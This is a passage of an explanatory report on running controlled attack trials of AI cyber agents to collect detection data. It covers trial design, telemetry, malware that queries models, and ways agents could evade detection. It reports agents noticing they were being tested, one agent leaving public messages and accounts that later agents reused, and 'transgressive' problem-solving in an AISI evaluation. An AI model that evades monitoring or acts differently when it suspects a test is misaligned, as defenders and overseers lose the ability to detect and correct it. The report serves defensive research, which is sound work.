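# Controlled attack trials of autonomous cyber agents as a source of detection data

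## What the trials are meant to supply

In a controlled attack trial, security researchers let an artificial intelligence (AI) system break into computers set up for the purpose. They record what the attack leaves behind for defenders, the people who watch an organization's machines and networks for signs of intrusion. Defenders often catch attackers by recognizing something they have seen before, but few have knowingly seen an attack that an AI system ran by itself.

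Defenders have seen many attacks that did not involve autonomous agents. When malicious software turns up on a machine, an analyst can take a copy, study the code and write a rule that detects further copies. Human hacking groups leave no comparable sample, but investigators have followed some of them through years of incidents and know their habits. Much of this knowledge is recorded in ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior kept by the American non-profit MITRE, which MITRE (2026) describes as grounded in real-world observations. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the catalog contains 971 pieces of software, 182 groups and 61 campaigns.

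Very little detection data exists for AI agents. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls identifying agent signatures an open research problem with "limited empirical data" behind it. Attempts to list the traces agents leave have had to rely on judgment. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to spot AI systems that have escaped human control, rates patterns in an agent's output as the most reliable sign and patterns in its timing as the least, because timing is easy to fake. The study bases these ratings on expert interviews and existing literature, and presents them as provisional until better evidence is available. Controlled attack trials are one way to collect that evidence.

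### An intrusion and the records it leaves

A cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a multi-step computer intrusion using tools. It consists of a model, which chooses each action based on the situation, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns their output.

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines built for attack and defense exercises. Suppose a researcher builds one that imitates a company's network, with a web server, a file server and a dozen office computers. The researcher gives a cyber agent initial access to the web server and tells it to collect the payroll folder. The agent does so in four steps.

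| Step | What a defender could see | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the network | Hundreds of short connections from the web server within a minute | Network Service Discovery |
| Finds a password in a configuration file | A program reading files it has never read before | Unsecured Credentials |
| Logs in to the file server | A backup account signing in from a machine it has never used | Valid Accounts |
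| Packs up the payroll folder | A compression command and a new archive file | Archive Collected Data |

Everything in the middle column is a trace: anything an attack leaves that a defender could observe, such as a log entry, a file, a command or a connection. Some writers call it an artifact. A trace can also be a pattern across several records. If the agent pauses for a few seconds between commands while the harness waits for the model to answer, the rhythm of those pauses is a trace too. (*Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the model and harness behind an attack, uses the word more broadly, for all the records that one attack leaves on its target.)

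Defenders see traces through telemetry, the records that monitoring tools collect from machines and networks. One such tool is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches a single machine for signs of attack and can act on them. A detection rule, or signature, raises an alert when telemetry meets a specified condition. At the imitation company, a rule might raise an alert whenever the backup account signs in from a machine it has not used in the past ninety days.

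The backup-account rule would flag the agent, but it would also flag a human thief or an administrator with a new laptop. A defender might therefore want two kinds of rules from a trial, those that catch attacks by agents and those that show an agent was responsible. The backup-account rule is fairly good at catching the attacks, but it cannot show that an agent carried them out.

ATT&CK has a similar limit. The catalog sorts behavior into tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the catalog with a year of activity from 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for using its Claude models for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted existing categories, but the catalog had no entry for the behavior they considered most dangerous, an AI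 system chaining the stages of an attack together and deciding for itself what to do next. The account behind the September 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code got the highest possible risk score, yet its 30 techniques were much like those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues used version 18 of ATT&CK. Version 20, released in October 2026, added AI-enabled techniques.

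A bare list of the techniques an agent used is therefore likely to look ordinary, because an administrator might do any of the four things in the table during normal work. The security company Irregular tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Its paper *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points to more useful signals in long sequences of related actions, in the way tools follow one another, and in the checks an agent runs to see whether its access worked. A trial that kept only single alerts would lose most of this information.

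### Three routes to agent signatures

In an appendix to their report, Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose three ways to find out what agents look like. Security researchers could run agents in controlled attack scenarios and study the traces. They could reason backward from what an agent needs to operate. Or they could collect data from real attacks, through incident reports and through honeypots, which are decoy systems with no legitimate users, built to attract and record attackers.

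Defenders can already deduce one possible sign of an agent from what it needs to run. An agent needs access to a model, and some recent malware gets it over the internet while running. Ukraine's computer emergency team documented one such program, LAMEHUG, in June 2025. Very little legitimate software behaves this way, so an unexpected connection from an ordinary program to a model provider is worth an alert. But this is a deduction about what should be visible, and an attacker who runs the model on private hardware would not produce that connection. Honeypots and incident reports record real attacks, but without confirmation of who or what carried them out. In a trial, the researcher knows which agent attacked, what it was told to do and when it started, but the setting is artificial.

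The appendix recommends trials with advanced agents "and their precursors". The advanced agents are what this literature calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, AI systems that can begin and sustain a whole cyber operation without human supervision, attack well-defended networks over weeks or longer, obtain their own computing power and money, and avoid shutdown. To qualify, an agent must at least be able to carry out an operation that would otherwise take about ten experienced hackers several months and up to $1 million. Precursors are present-day agents that can do part of this.

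Controlled trials are meant to supply detection data before real attacks do, mainly because waiting means learning from victims. Rules that match known signatures work only after somebody has observed the threat, and the first observation of a new kind of attacker is normally a real breach. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, drawing on Lohn's modeling in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, argue that modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's chances, because an intruder must evade monitoring at every step. For example, an intrusion might take ten steps, each with the same independent chance of raising an alarm, with one alarm enough to throw the intruder out. If that chance is 5%, the intruder gets through about 60% of the time. If it is 15%, the intruder gets through about 20% of the time.

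A decent objection to studying precursors is that they may not resemble later agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues themselves expect signatures to shift as models, harnesses and tools change. A rule learned from one year's agent could be worthless against the next year's. This objection seems right for traces that come from a particular model's quirks, but less worrying for traces that come from the task, because any agent trying to get the payroll folder has to get into the file server somehow. Repeating a trial with each new generation of agents would show which traces last.

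### How a trial differs from an evaluation or an exercise

Researchers often let AI agents attack practice networks, usually to find out how capable the agents are. These capability evaluations measure whether the agent succeeds. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could both complete all 32 steps of a simulated intrusion, though Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that the networks were small and weakly defended. The result is important for judging what agents can do, but it doesn't show defenders what those steps would have looked like in the logs.

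Trials meant to supply detection data are sometimes confused with capability evaluations. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, for example, cite Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, an article about capability evaluations, as the source for their proposal on trials. The article describes a move from testing single skills, such as exploiting one flaw, to testing whole chains of attack in realistic settings. It does not describe collecting traces.

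An evaluation can become a trial with fairly small changes, mainly running a defender's monitoring tools on the range and keeping their output. Failed attacks then become useful data. An agent that tries forty passwords without getting in scores zero in an evaluation, but it leaves forty records of how it guesses. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of agents as a cheap substitute for human experts in simulated attacks, comes close to making this change. Its agents left traces that correspond directly to what EDR tools and central log systems already look for, such as repeated use of the Windows command tool PowerShell. But the study leaves it to future work to measure which behaviors would raise a confident alert and which would go undetected.

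Defense exercises instead test whether the defender succeeds. The best-known is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn (CCDCOE) organizes every year. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* describes the 2026 edition, in which 16 teams spent two days defending a simulated nation. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform quotes the center's director, Tõnis Saar, as saying that teams "are testing their skills in defending IT systems". The attackers work live, and their role is to put the defenders under pressure. In a trial, the attack is the object of study, and the defender may be a person, a defender agent (an AI agent that monitors and protects the network) or just a set of recording tools.

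One event could serve more than one of these purposes. Irregular recommends that AI developers measure both what an agent achieves and how its actions appear in the model provider's telemetry, and that operators of critical systems ask how visible the same campaign would be in their own logs.

### The predicted detection gap

Mittelsteadt and colleagues think agents will be harder to detect than conventional attackers, and they call a "significant detection gap" likely. Their three reasons are all forecasts, and trials can test some better than others.

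The main concern is that agents may vary their behavior too much to be detected reliably. Detection rules need a pattern that recurs, and tools that look for unusual activity need that activity to stand out. In 2025 Google's threat intelligence team documented PROMPTFLUX, malware containing an instruction for a Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour. A rule that matched the exact file would be out of date after each rewrite. Beyond changes in code, Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to change tactics as they go, keep each action too small to notice, and pass for benign AI agents that do legitimate work such as system administration.

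But an agent could write a new program every time and still look for passwords in the same places in the same order. *Say Shibboleth* assumes that models and harnesses have built-in biases that show in how an agent treats a target, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that early research has found some detectable signatures. This is the prediction that trials can best test, because researchers can run one agent against the same range many times and count which behaviors recur.

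They also predict that attackers will spread the work across several models and providers, so that no single company sees enough to recognize an attack. Jones and colleagues, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that dividing malicious coding tasks between two models raised the success rate to 43%, from 3% when the models worked alone. This is a serious problem for model providers but a smaller one for the owner of the file server, because the activity in all four rows of the table appears in the company's telemetry whichever model directed it. Splitting the work might still make it harder to identify a particular model from its traces, which a trial could test by comparing single-model and mixed attacks.

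The last forecast concerns the number of attacks. Sophisticated attacks used to take up skilled people's time, which kept them rare enough for security teams to investigate each one properly. If computing power becomes the main limit, many organizations could face such attacks at once. The bodies through which they share warnings mostly cover one industry or one country. A trial with one agent on one range provides almost no evidence about this forecast. Testing it would require running many agents at once against a defending team with a fixed number of analysts.

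### What a trace costs an attacker to change

Some traces are far more useful than others. The usual ranking comes from security researcher David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), which sorts traces by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders learn to block them.

Hash values, short codes computed from a file's contents, are at the bottom of Bianco's Pyramid of Pain. A match is nearly conclusive, but changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code. Internet addresses come next, and an attacker can switch them very easily. Domain names are slightly harder to change because someone has to register and pay for them. The distinctive marks that an attacker's activity leaves on networks and machines are in the middle. Bianco's example is a scanning program that identifies itself to websites with a label that is off by one space or semicolon. If defenders block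 that label, the attacker has to work out what gave the program away and fix it. Tools are higher up, since an attacker who loses one must find or write another and learn to use it. Tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the attacker's behavior, are at the top. An attacker whose behavior no longer works has to learn a new way of operating or give up.

Bianco drew the pyramid after the security company Mandiant published a large report on a Chinese hacking group. Defenders focused on the long list of domain names, and he saw much less discussion of the data on more than 40 of the group's tools. Defenders using trial data could make the same mistake, with worse results. File hashes and addresses are the easiest data to extract from a trial's logs, but the addresses belong to the range, so a rule that used them would detect nothing elsewhere.

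A detection rule must also be accurate, even if it looks for something attackers find hard to change. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), a MITRE project that scores detection rules against Bianco's levels, distinguishes accuracy from robustness. An accurate rule gives few false alarms and misses few attacks, and a robust one stays accurate when attackers find new ways to carry out the same technique. Improving one quality can reduce the other. The backup-account rule is fairly robust, because a thief who wants to use that account will usually come from an unfamiliar machine, but it loses some accuracy whenever the IT department gets a new laptop.

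Bianco's ranking also assumes that changing methods takes human effort, in hours of research, programming and practice, which may not hold for agents. An agent that can write a replacement tool in minutes needs much less of that effort, so the upper-middle of the pyramid may be easier for it to change than Bianco supposed. The same may or may not be true of the top. A trial can measure this directly by blocking a tool the agent relies on and timing how long the agent takes to carry on without it.

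## How a trial is designed and what it records

To time how long an agent takes to recover from a blocked tool, a researcher has to know when the agent lost the tool, what it tried next, and which of those attempts the monitoring tools detected. Whether a trial can provide this information depends mostly on choices the researcher makes before the attack starts.

### The network and the people on it

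A practice network should be large enough that the agent has to move through it, and small enough that researchers can watch every machine. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) used seven Windows machines and one Linux machine, split between two separately managed groups of Windows domains. The attacker had to steal passwords and cross from one group to the other. An attack took one to two hours. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight ranges with a total of 156 internal machines. Some services on these ranges have no weakness to exploit, so the agent has to work out where to attack.

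Many ranges contain a route that the designers planted, which can mislead a detection study. If agents can only reach the payroll folder with a password stored in one configuration file, every agent that succeeds will read that file. The trace will then look universal, even though the range's design caused it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this problem in its hardest range, Zero Energy, by not planting a route, and the two models that solved it found their own (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

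Practice networks also tend to be very quiet, so a detection rule tested on one will look much more accurate than it is. At a real company, the rule has to work while people mistype passwords, install updates and open files they have never opened before. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study by Yang and colleagues in which security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or about 2 to 13 a day, had any connection to a true attack.

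A trial needs simulated users and background traffic. The lab that Prinos and Brush used had no interactive users, so they left out protections against malicious websites. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of simulated attack scenarios, has simulated employees whose caution about security varies with their role. They are there mainly to respond when the agent tries to deceive them. For a detection study, they would also have to spend most of the day doing ordinary work.

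### Monitoring tools and defenders

Researchers must also decide what to record and in how much detail. Prinos and Brush collected records from the attacking tool, from Microsoft Defender XDR (a commercial EDR product), and from the event logs on each Windows machine. They needed the machines' own logs because some events recorded there do not reliably reach the central log. *Say Shibboleth* analyzes selected fields from each request and leaves the full network traffic for later work. The researchers thought that drawing general conclusions from raw traffic would require attacks from many more machines and locations. Raw records are still worth keeping where storage allows, since nobody knows in advance which detail will reveal an agent.

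A trial's results also depend heavily on who is defending. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had its human attack team run the same playbook against two organizations at the same time. At one, staff caught the first malicious file and disconnected the affected machines after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the attackers eventually read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed. The sample is tiny, and the organizations differed in many ways besides their staff, but the comparison shows that defenders can miss an attack either because it left few traces or because nobody looked at them.

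A defender that stops the attack also limits the data a trial can collect. In the early runs by Prinos and Brush, the EDR product's automatic response isolated machines and blocked the attacker's actions before they could produce telemetry, leaving several runs in a row nearly empty. Researchers could switch the automatic response off, but Prinos and Brush point out that it is fully on by default, so the results might not apply to ordinary companies. Running each attack under both settings seems the best answer, though it doubles the number of runs. Researchers would then see everything the agent does when left alone and how it reacts when the defender intervenes.

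### Agents, tasks and wordings

A trace can come from the model, the harness, the task or the wording of the instructions, and a trial can separate these sources only if it varies them. *Say Shibboleth*, one of the more carefully designed trials, tested 15 models, most of them in three popular harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. It used seven tasks, including collecting passwords, copying sensitive data and gaining access without attracting attention, and wrote each task in five wordings. The task and wording were chosen at random for each run.

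One gap in the design is that Claude Opus 5 ran only in Claude Code, a fourth harness that no other model used. Any habit seen in those runs could come from either the model or the harness, as the researchers acknowledge in the part of the study on identifying harnesses. Another gap is that each pairing of model and harness had six runs, so no pairing could cover all seven tasks on a given target.

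The information an agent starts with also affects the results. Liu and colleagues wrote three versions of the instructions for attacks inside a network. The shortest gives only the address of the entry point, the next adds a map of the network, and the fullest adds known vulnerabilities and hints. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 31.7% of these tasks with the least information and 46.3% with more concrete hints. Starting information may also change the traces available for detection. An agent with a map has less reason to scan, so the burst of short connections in the payroll example might never appear.

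Mistakes in a prompt's wording can also change an agent's behavior. AISI's *Incident Report* describes runs in July 2026 in which a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable to agents within its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably push models toward more transgressive problem-solving, though some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Traces from a broken task could therefore show an agent in a situation that real attackers seldom create.

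### How many runs are enough

Agents do not behave identically each time, so a single run is weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves. Suppose the payroll agent reads the same configuration file in 20 of 20 independent runs. If it reads the file with probability *p* in any single run, the chance of this result is *p*²⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 86% and smaller when *p* is lower. The researcher can therefore put a 95% lower bound of about 86% on how often this agent reads the file.

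Fewer runs give a much weaker result. *Say Shibboleth* ran each pairing six times. If the agent reads the file in all six runs, the lower bound on how often it does so is only 61%. Raising that bound to 95% would take 59 runs without a miss.

Twenty runs of one model in one harness show only how that agent behaves, not how other models or harnesses would, however consistent the result. If a researcher runs five models four times each and sees the trace every time, the sample size for a claim about models in general is five, not 20. The lower bound on the share of models that leave the trace is then 55%. Even that bound assumes the researcher picked the five at random from the models attackers use, whereas in practice researchers pick models that are popular, available and will carry out the attack.

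The runs also have to be independent, because runs that affect one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. This is hard to arrange. Prinos and Brush found that alerts left over from one attack made the EDR product treat the machines as high-risk and interrupt the next attack. They eventually cleared the old alerts and reset the risk scores between runs. In the July evaluation at AISI, which gave agents access to the internet, one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

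### Why ground truth needs two logs

Ground truth here means a reliable account of what the agent did and when. Researchers can compare this account with what the monitoring tools detected. It requires one log from the agent's side and another from the target's side.

Suppose the agent takes 100 actions on the imitation company's network, and the monitoring tools raise 30 alerts. After matching the two logs, the researcher finds that 20 alerts correspond to separate actions by the agent and 10 are unrelated to it. The tools therefore missed 80 actions and raised 10 false alarms. The researcher needs both logs to find this, because the target's log alone would not show the 80 misses and the agent's log alone would not show which actions a defender could have seen.

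The agent's log should contain each command, its output, the time of both, and any reasoning the model wrote down. An agent's report of success is not enough, since it can be wrong. Liu and colleagues check each reported success against evidence from the running system. The target's log should contain everything the monitoring tools collected, including events that raised no alert.

Matching the agent's commands to logged events requires clocks that agree. If the file server's clock runs 40 seconds fast, the researcher may attribute a login to the wrong command, because an agent can issue several commands in that time. Researchers can synchronize the machines beforehand or measure the differences and correct for them. Prinos and Brush matched events by machine and time, allowing for late reports and clock drift. They also labeled each of the attacker's actions with its ATT&CK technique and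 any protective setting that should have stopped it, so they could look for missing responses as well as recorded ones.

### What a commercial EDR product recorded

A June 2026 study by Prinos and Brush shows how much can go wrong even with both logs. They work for the security company Horizon3.ai and used its product NodeZero, which carries out multi-step intrusions automatically, as the attacker. Between attacks, one of two AI models chose which of Microsoft's protective settings to turn on. They ran 20 attacks over nine days and analyzed about 2,400 events from the attacker's side and 207,000 alerts from the defender's.

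Their first lesson is that the EDR product produces telemetry for analysts at work, and this telemetry makes poor scientific data. One protective rule is supposed to stop the theft of passwords from Windows memory. It fired 55 times, while the attacker made 370 attempts at this kind of theft, so a quick reading would be that it caught 15% of them. In fact none of its alerts came within a minute of a matching attempt. A standard Windows process had set off 38 of the 55, and Prinos and Brush concluded that the rule was reacting to normal system activity. (A later passage in the paper gives that process a larger share, 89%, but the conclusion is the same.)

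A second rule, meant to detect commands run remotely, fired 47 times against 66 such actions, and again no alert came within a minute of a matching action. Most of these alerts did involve programs that the attacker had started, but the product reports such events at most once an hour for each process, so the timing did not match. Both rules therefore scored zero, the first because it watched the wrong thing and the second because it reported on a schedule that suits an analyst. The attacker's log also showed 15 actions that the EDR product had apparently blocked, but two of them had no matching block in the product's telemetry. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the defender's record can be incomplete.

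The second lesson is that researchers have to work out which policy stopped the attacker. The settings that the AI models chose accounted for 51 of roughly 4,800 blocks, or about 1%. Microsoft's automatic response, which the models could not configure, accounted for the rest. Anyone who looked only at the total would have credited the models with blocks that Microsoft's product made. Researchers could make the same mistake when studying detection rules, because a new rule can look effective when something else raised the alarm.

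Finally, the EDR product's behavior changed during the test. In two attacks two days apart, on the same lab with the same settings, the number of automatic containment actions rose from 111 to 991. Leftover alerts probably caused some of this increase, because the starting figures were far lower once Prinos and Brush began a full cleanup between runs. Even with the cleanup, containment actions rose from 71 to 924 in the last pair of trials, where one model's only choice was to leave a protection switched off, which was already the default. Nearly all the containment actions affected the user account the attacker had started from, so a different starting account might have produced quite different results.

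The study leaves open whether its figures would hold for attackers built on language models or for other EDR products, but the practical advice on measurement applies fairly well to both. A trial should record the product's version and settings, repeat the baseline attack throughout the test period, and mix the different kinds of attack together. If all the agent attacks run in the first week and all the human attacks in the second, a change in the EDR product will look like a difference between agents and humans.

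### Comparison groups

A researcher who finds a trace in every run of a cyber agent still has to find out what it indicates. For example, a cyber agent pauses between commands. A human intruder also pauses, though probably less regularly, while a scripted attack tool, meaning conventional software that follows fixed logic, hardly needs to. But a benign agent that backs up the payroll folder for the IT department may pause in the same way as a cyber agent, because it can run on the same model and harness. The researcher might then be able to use the pauses to detect an agent, but not to tell whether it is attacking.

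A detection study therefore needs human testers, scripted tools and benign agents on the same network, under the same monitoring, and preferably working on similar files. The humans and scripts help show whether a trace is specific to agents, and the benign agents help show whether it is specific to attacks.

Published trials include parts of this design. The training company Hack The Box compared AI teams with 403 human teams, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents*. The AI teams matched the humans on simple problems and did much worse on multi-step ones, though newer models have made that result out of date. The trial compared the two groups' success on the tasks, not the traces they left. CISA's exercise had human attackers and real defenders but no agents. AISI estimates how long its ranges would take a human expert,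 which helps judge difficulty but doesn't show a defender what the human's attack would look like.

Prinos and Brush recorded an automated attack tool in detail but did not include a language-model attacker. *Say Shibboleth* includes many language-model attackers and no other kind, because it studies which agent carried out an attack, not whether an agent did. The biggest gap is that none of the trials in this section puts benign agents on the same network as the attackers. Researchers do collect traces of agents doing harmless work. For example, *Say Shibboleth* cites work by Lugoloobi and colleagues that identified 14 models from their behavior while browsing websites.

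This gap matters because false alarms are the usual reason a rule is unusable. If none of 20 benign-agent runs sets off a rule, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as before. At a company whose agents carry out 1,000 jobs a day, that rule could produce about 140 false alarms daily.

### What existing environments record

Researchers have recently built several realistic environments, mainly because models had become too capable for the older tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said public benchmarks were "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Most of the new environments still record the agent's progress in much more detail than how visible it is to defenders.

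| Environment | Defenses the agent meets | What the environment records |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's The Last Ones | No active defenders or defensive tools | Steps and milestones completed |
| AISI's Zero Energy | Stronger security controls | Whether the agent solves the range |
| Liu and colleagues' AgentCyberRange | Honeypots, host defenses or a monitoring operator on some ranges | Verified compromises and logs of the agent's run |
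| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Monitoring tools that respond, simulated employees | Failures in planning, choosing between paths and troubleshooting |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | The protections of real phones, databases and other systems | Hidden flags and markers of partial progress |
| Prinos and Brush's lab | Commercial EDR with automatic response | Attacker's and defender's events, matched by machine and time |

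The Last Ones is the 32-step range that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and scores an agent by how many it reaches. The agent works in a standard harness with a common set of attack tools. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it faces no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. It therefore has no reason to avoid detection, and its traces are probably easier to detect than those of an agent whose operator wants to avoid being caught.

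In April 2026, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring, EDR and real-time incident response. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described its two existing ranges as small, undefended networks to which it was adding active defenses. The newer ranges are harder. AISI credits Zero Energy with "stronger security controls", and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes three new ranges in much the same terms. But those controls could be purely preventive, and the descriptions do not establish that anyone was actively defending the networks or that AISI counted the alerts its agents set off.

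AgentCyberRange comes closer to what a detection study needs. Some of its ranges have antivirus software, EDR-like defenses or an operator who reacts to suspicious behavior, and Liu and colleagues report that agents triggered honeypots and left warning signs. Each agent is scored on which systems it compromises. Since the environment is open source, another team could add full monitoring and rerun the attacks to collect their traces.

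Irregular's CyScenarioBench has defensive tools that respond to the agent, and it records where the agent loses track of the situation or follows a dead end. These failures could well be visible to a defender, for example as repeated attempts to use access that no longer exists, but the scenarios are private, so outside researchers can't check this. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the agent attacks real systems with nothing planted. To record partial progress, researchers install an app with a unique name on a phone and give the agent access only through the browser. If the name turns up in the model's reasoning, the agent has seen something the browser should have hidden. The phone may have no record of this, which is another reason to keep the agent's log. Irregular mentions tasks that require the agent to avoid triggering alerts only as a possible extension.

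### Agents that refuse

Many capable models refuse to carry out attacks, which biases the sample. *Say Shibboleth* could include few proprietary models because the most capable ones would not perform the tasks. It did include Claude Opus 5, through a program that gives approved security researchers wider access. If the most capable models also attack differently, perhaps with fewer failed attempts, detection rules based on the models that comply will work best against less capable attackers.

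How much this matters depends on what the rules are for. Models refuse criminals too, and many criminals will use whichever models comply. *Say Shibboleth* deliberately included models that had turned up in real incidents, such as DeepSeek's. A sample of willing models arguably suits a company worried about attacks this year. It is less representative of the highly autonomous agents that trials with precursors are supposed to prepare for.

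Trusted testers can avoid refusals by running models with their cyber safeguards disabled, as AISI did in the Zero Energy tests. AISI says that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. This approach lets trials include the most capable models, but few research groups have such access, and testing without safeguards carries its own risks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are more widely available. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks. A trial that uses the best open-weight models may therefore miss only about half a year of progress, a much smaller bias than leaving out capable models altogether.

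### Agents that notice the test

An agent may also behave differently if it realizes that the network is artificial. *Say Shibboleth* describes a side experiment of 60 runs that tested whether agents would reveal their identity to a decoy service. In 20 of those runs, the agent looked up the name for the target's network address and got back the name of the lab's container, which included the word "trap". The researchers excluded these runs when counting how many agents saw the identity request as hostile.

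Intruders often look up a machine's name early on, so this leak was easy to trigger, and a less revealing name would easily have prevented it. Other clues are harder to remove. In April 2026, AISI reported on an experiment with the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

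Researchers can try to measure suspicion by reading the agent's reasoning and by questioning it afterwards. While designing the decoys for *Say Shibboleth*, the team kept each agent's context after an attack and asked whether it thought the target was a honeypot. The answers need careful interpretation because the question itself can prompt suspicion. In the side experiment, no agent treated the decoy's standard identity field as hostile during the attack, but two of nine gave it as a reason for suspicion when asked later. After its July evaluation, AISI also could not say with certainty when its agents had believed they were in a test.

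The direction of the bias is unclear, because an agent that suspects a test might become careless if nothing seems to be at stake, or more cautious if it expects traps. Researchers could find out by comparing traces from runs in which the agent noticed the test with traces from runs in which it didn't. The 20 runs with the leaked name would be a reasonable place to start.

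## Traces predicted from what an agent needs to operate

Researchers can work out which traces to look for before running a trial, because each thing a cyber agent needs to operate should leave a trace. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list four needs: chaining tools together, getting computing power, consulting a model, and keeping access to the systems it has entered. An agent on a long task also has to keep notes, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

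Reasoning from what an agent needs can show that a trace exists, but the trace may be on a computer the defender can't see. For example, an agent that steals the payroll folder has to query a model, but if it does so from the attacker's computer, the company will have no record of the query. A useful prediction also has to cover where the trace appears, which legitimate software leaves the same trace, and what change of setup would remove it.

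### Malware that consults a model

The need to consult a model is the easiest to study because investigators have already found malware that does it. In July 2025, Ukrainian government bodies received emails that seemed to come from a ministry representative and carried a program called LAMEHUG. According to a report by Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA (*UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector*, 2025), LAMEHUG sent written instructions to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The model turned the instructions into Windows commands, which LAMEHUG ran to gather details about the computer and copy documents into a folder. LAMEHUG then sent the results to the attacker.

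CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to the hacking group APT28. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, describes the group as controlled by Russian special services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL. Google dates its own discovery to June, while CERT-UA says it first received information on July 10.

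PROMPTFLUX, the program with the instruction to rewrite itself every hour, was much less developed. It asked Gemini for code to help it avoid antivirus software, but in the version Google describes most fully, the function for replacing its own code was switched off. Google considered the malware to be in development or testing and unable to compromise a victim's machine.

Neither program is a cyber agent in the full sense. LAMEHUG's instructions were fixed in advance, and the program ran the model's commands without returning the results to the model. The two cases therefore provide evidence about one need, consulting a model, but little evidence about how an agent plans an intrusion.

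LAMEHUG and PROMPTFLUX show that some traces can survive changes in the code. Qwen could word LAMEHUG's commands differently each time, but its instructions specified the folder for the stolen files, so they should always end up in the same place. PROMPTFLUX's prompt required Gemini to keep the rewriting function and the API key (the code that identifies a customer to the provider) in every new version. Each version would therefore still have to contact Gemini, so a rule that looked for that connection would keep working.

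Defenders have already used this kind of trace. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google found PROMPTFLUX by scanning files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, for code that called Gemini. This is decent evidence that predicting traces from an agent's needs works, although Google searched files rather than a victim's network traffic. A search for calls to Gemini would also miss malware that uses another model.

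A connection to a model provider is more suspicious from some machines than from others. *Analytics Story*, the security company Splunk's guidance on detecting LAMEHUG, describes Hugging Face traffic as abnormal in most companies. But *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 43% ran at least two AI coding tools. A connection from the payroll company's file server would be surprising, but an alert about one from a programmer's laptop would probably be a false alarm caused by a coding agent.

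### Where the model and harness run

LAMEHUG ran on the victim's machine, so its requests to the model crossed the victim's network. In the payroll example, the agent's harness could easily stay on the attacker's computer, send each command to the company's web server, and pass the output to the model. The company would see the commands arrive but not the requests to the model, which would travel between the attacker and the provider.

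The model provider could still notice the attack, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign of September 2025. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the provider can't see the attack either. Finding no connection to a model is therefore very weak evidence that no agent is involved.

An attacker could also run a model on the victim's hardware. Requests to the model could then stay inside the network, but running it would leave other traces, such as large files, the software needed to run it, and heavy processor use. Canale and Soulis detected one stand-in for a local model from the port it used, and another from the name of a software component it loaded. Employees who run models on their laptops leave the same traces.

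Malware can use an AI tool that the victim has already installed. Google observed this in real operations with QUIETVAULT, which steals credentials for software-development accounts and uses AI tools on the victim's machine to search for more secrets. Any connection to a model then comes from a legitimate program, so a detection rule that exempts approved AI tools would miss it.

### What encrypted traffic and endpoint records reveal

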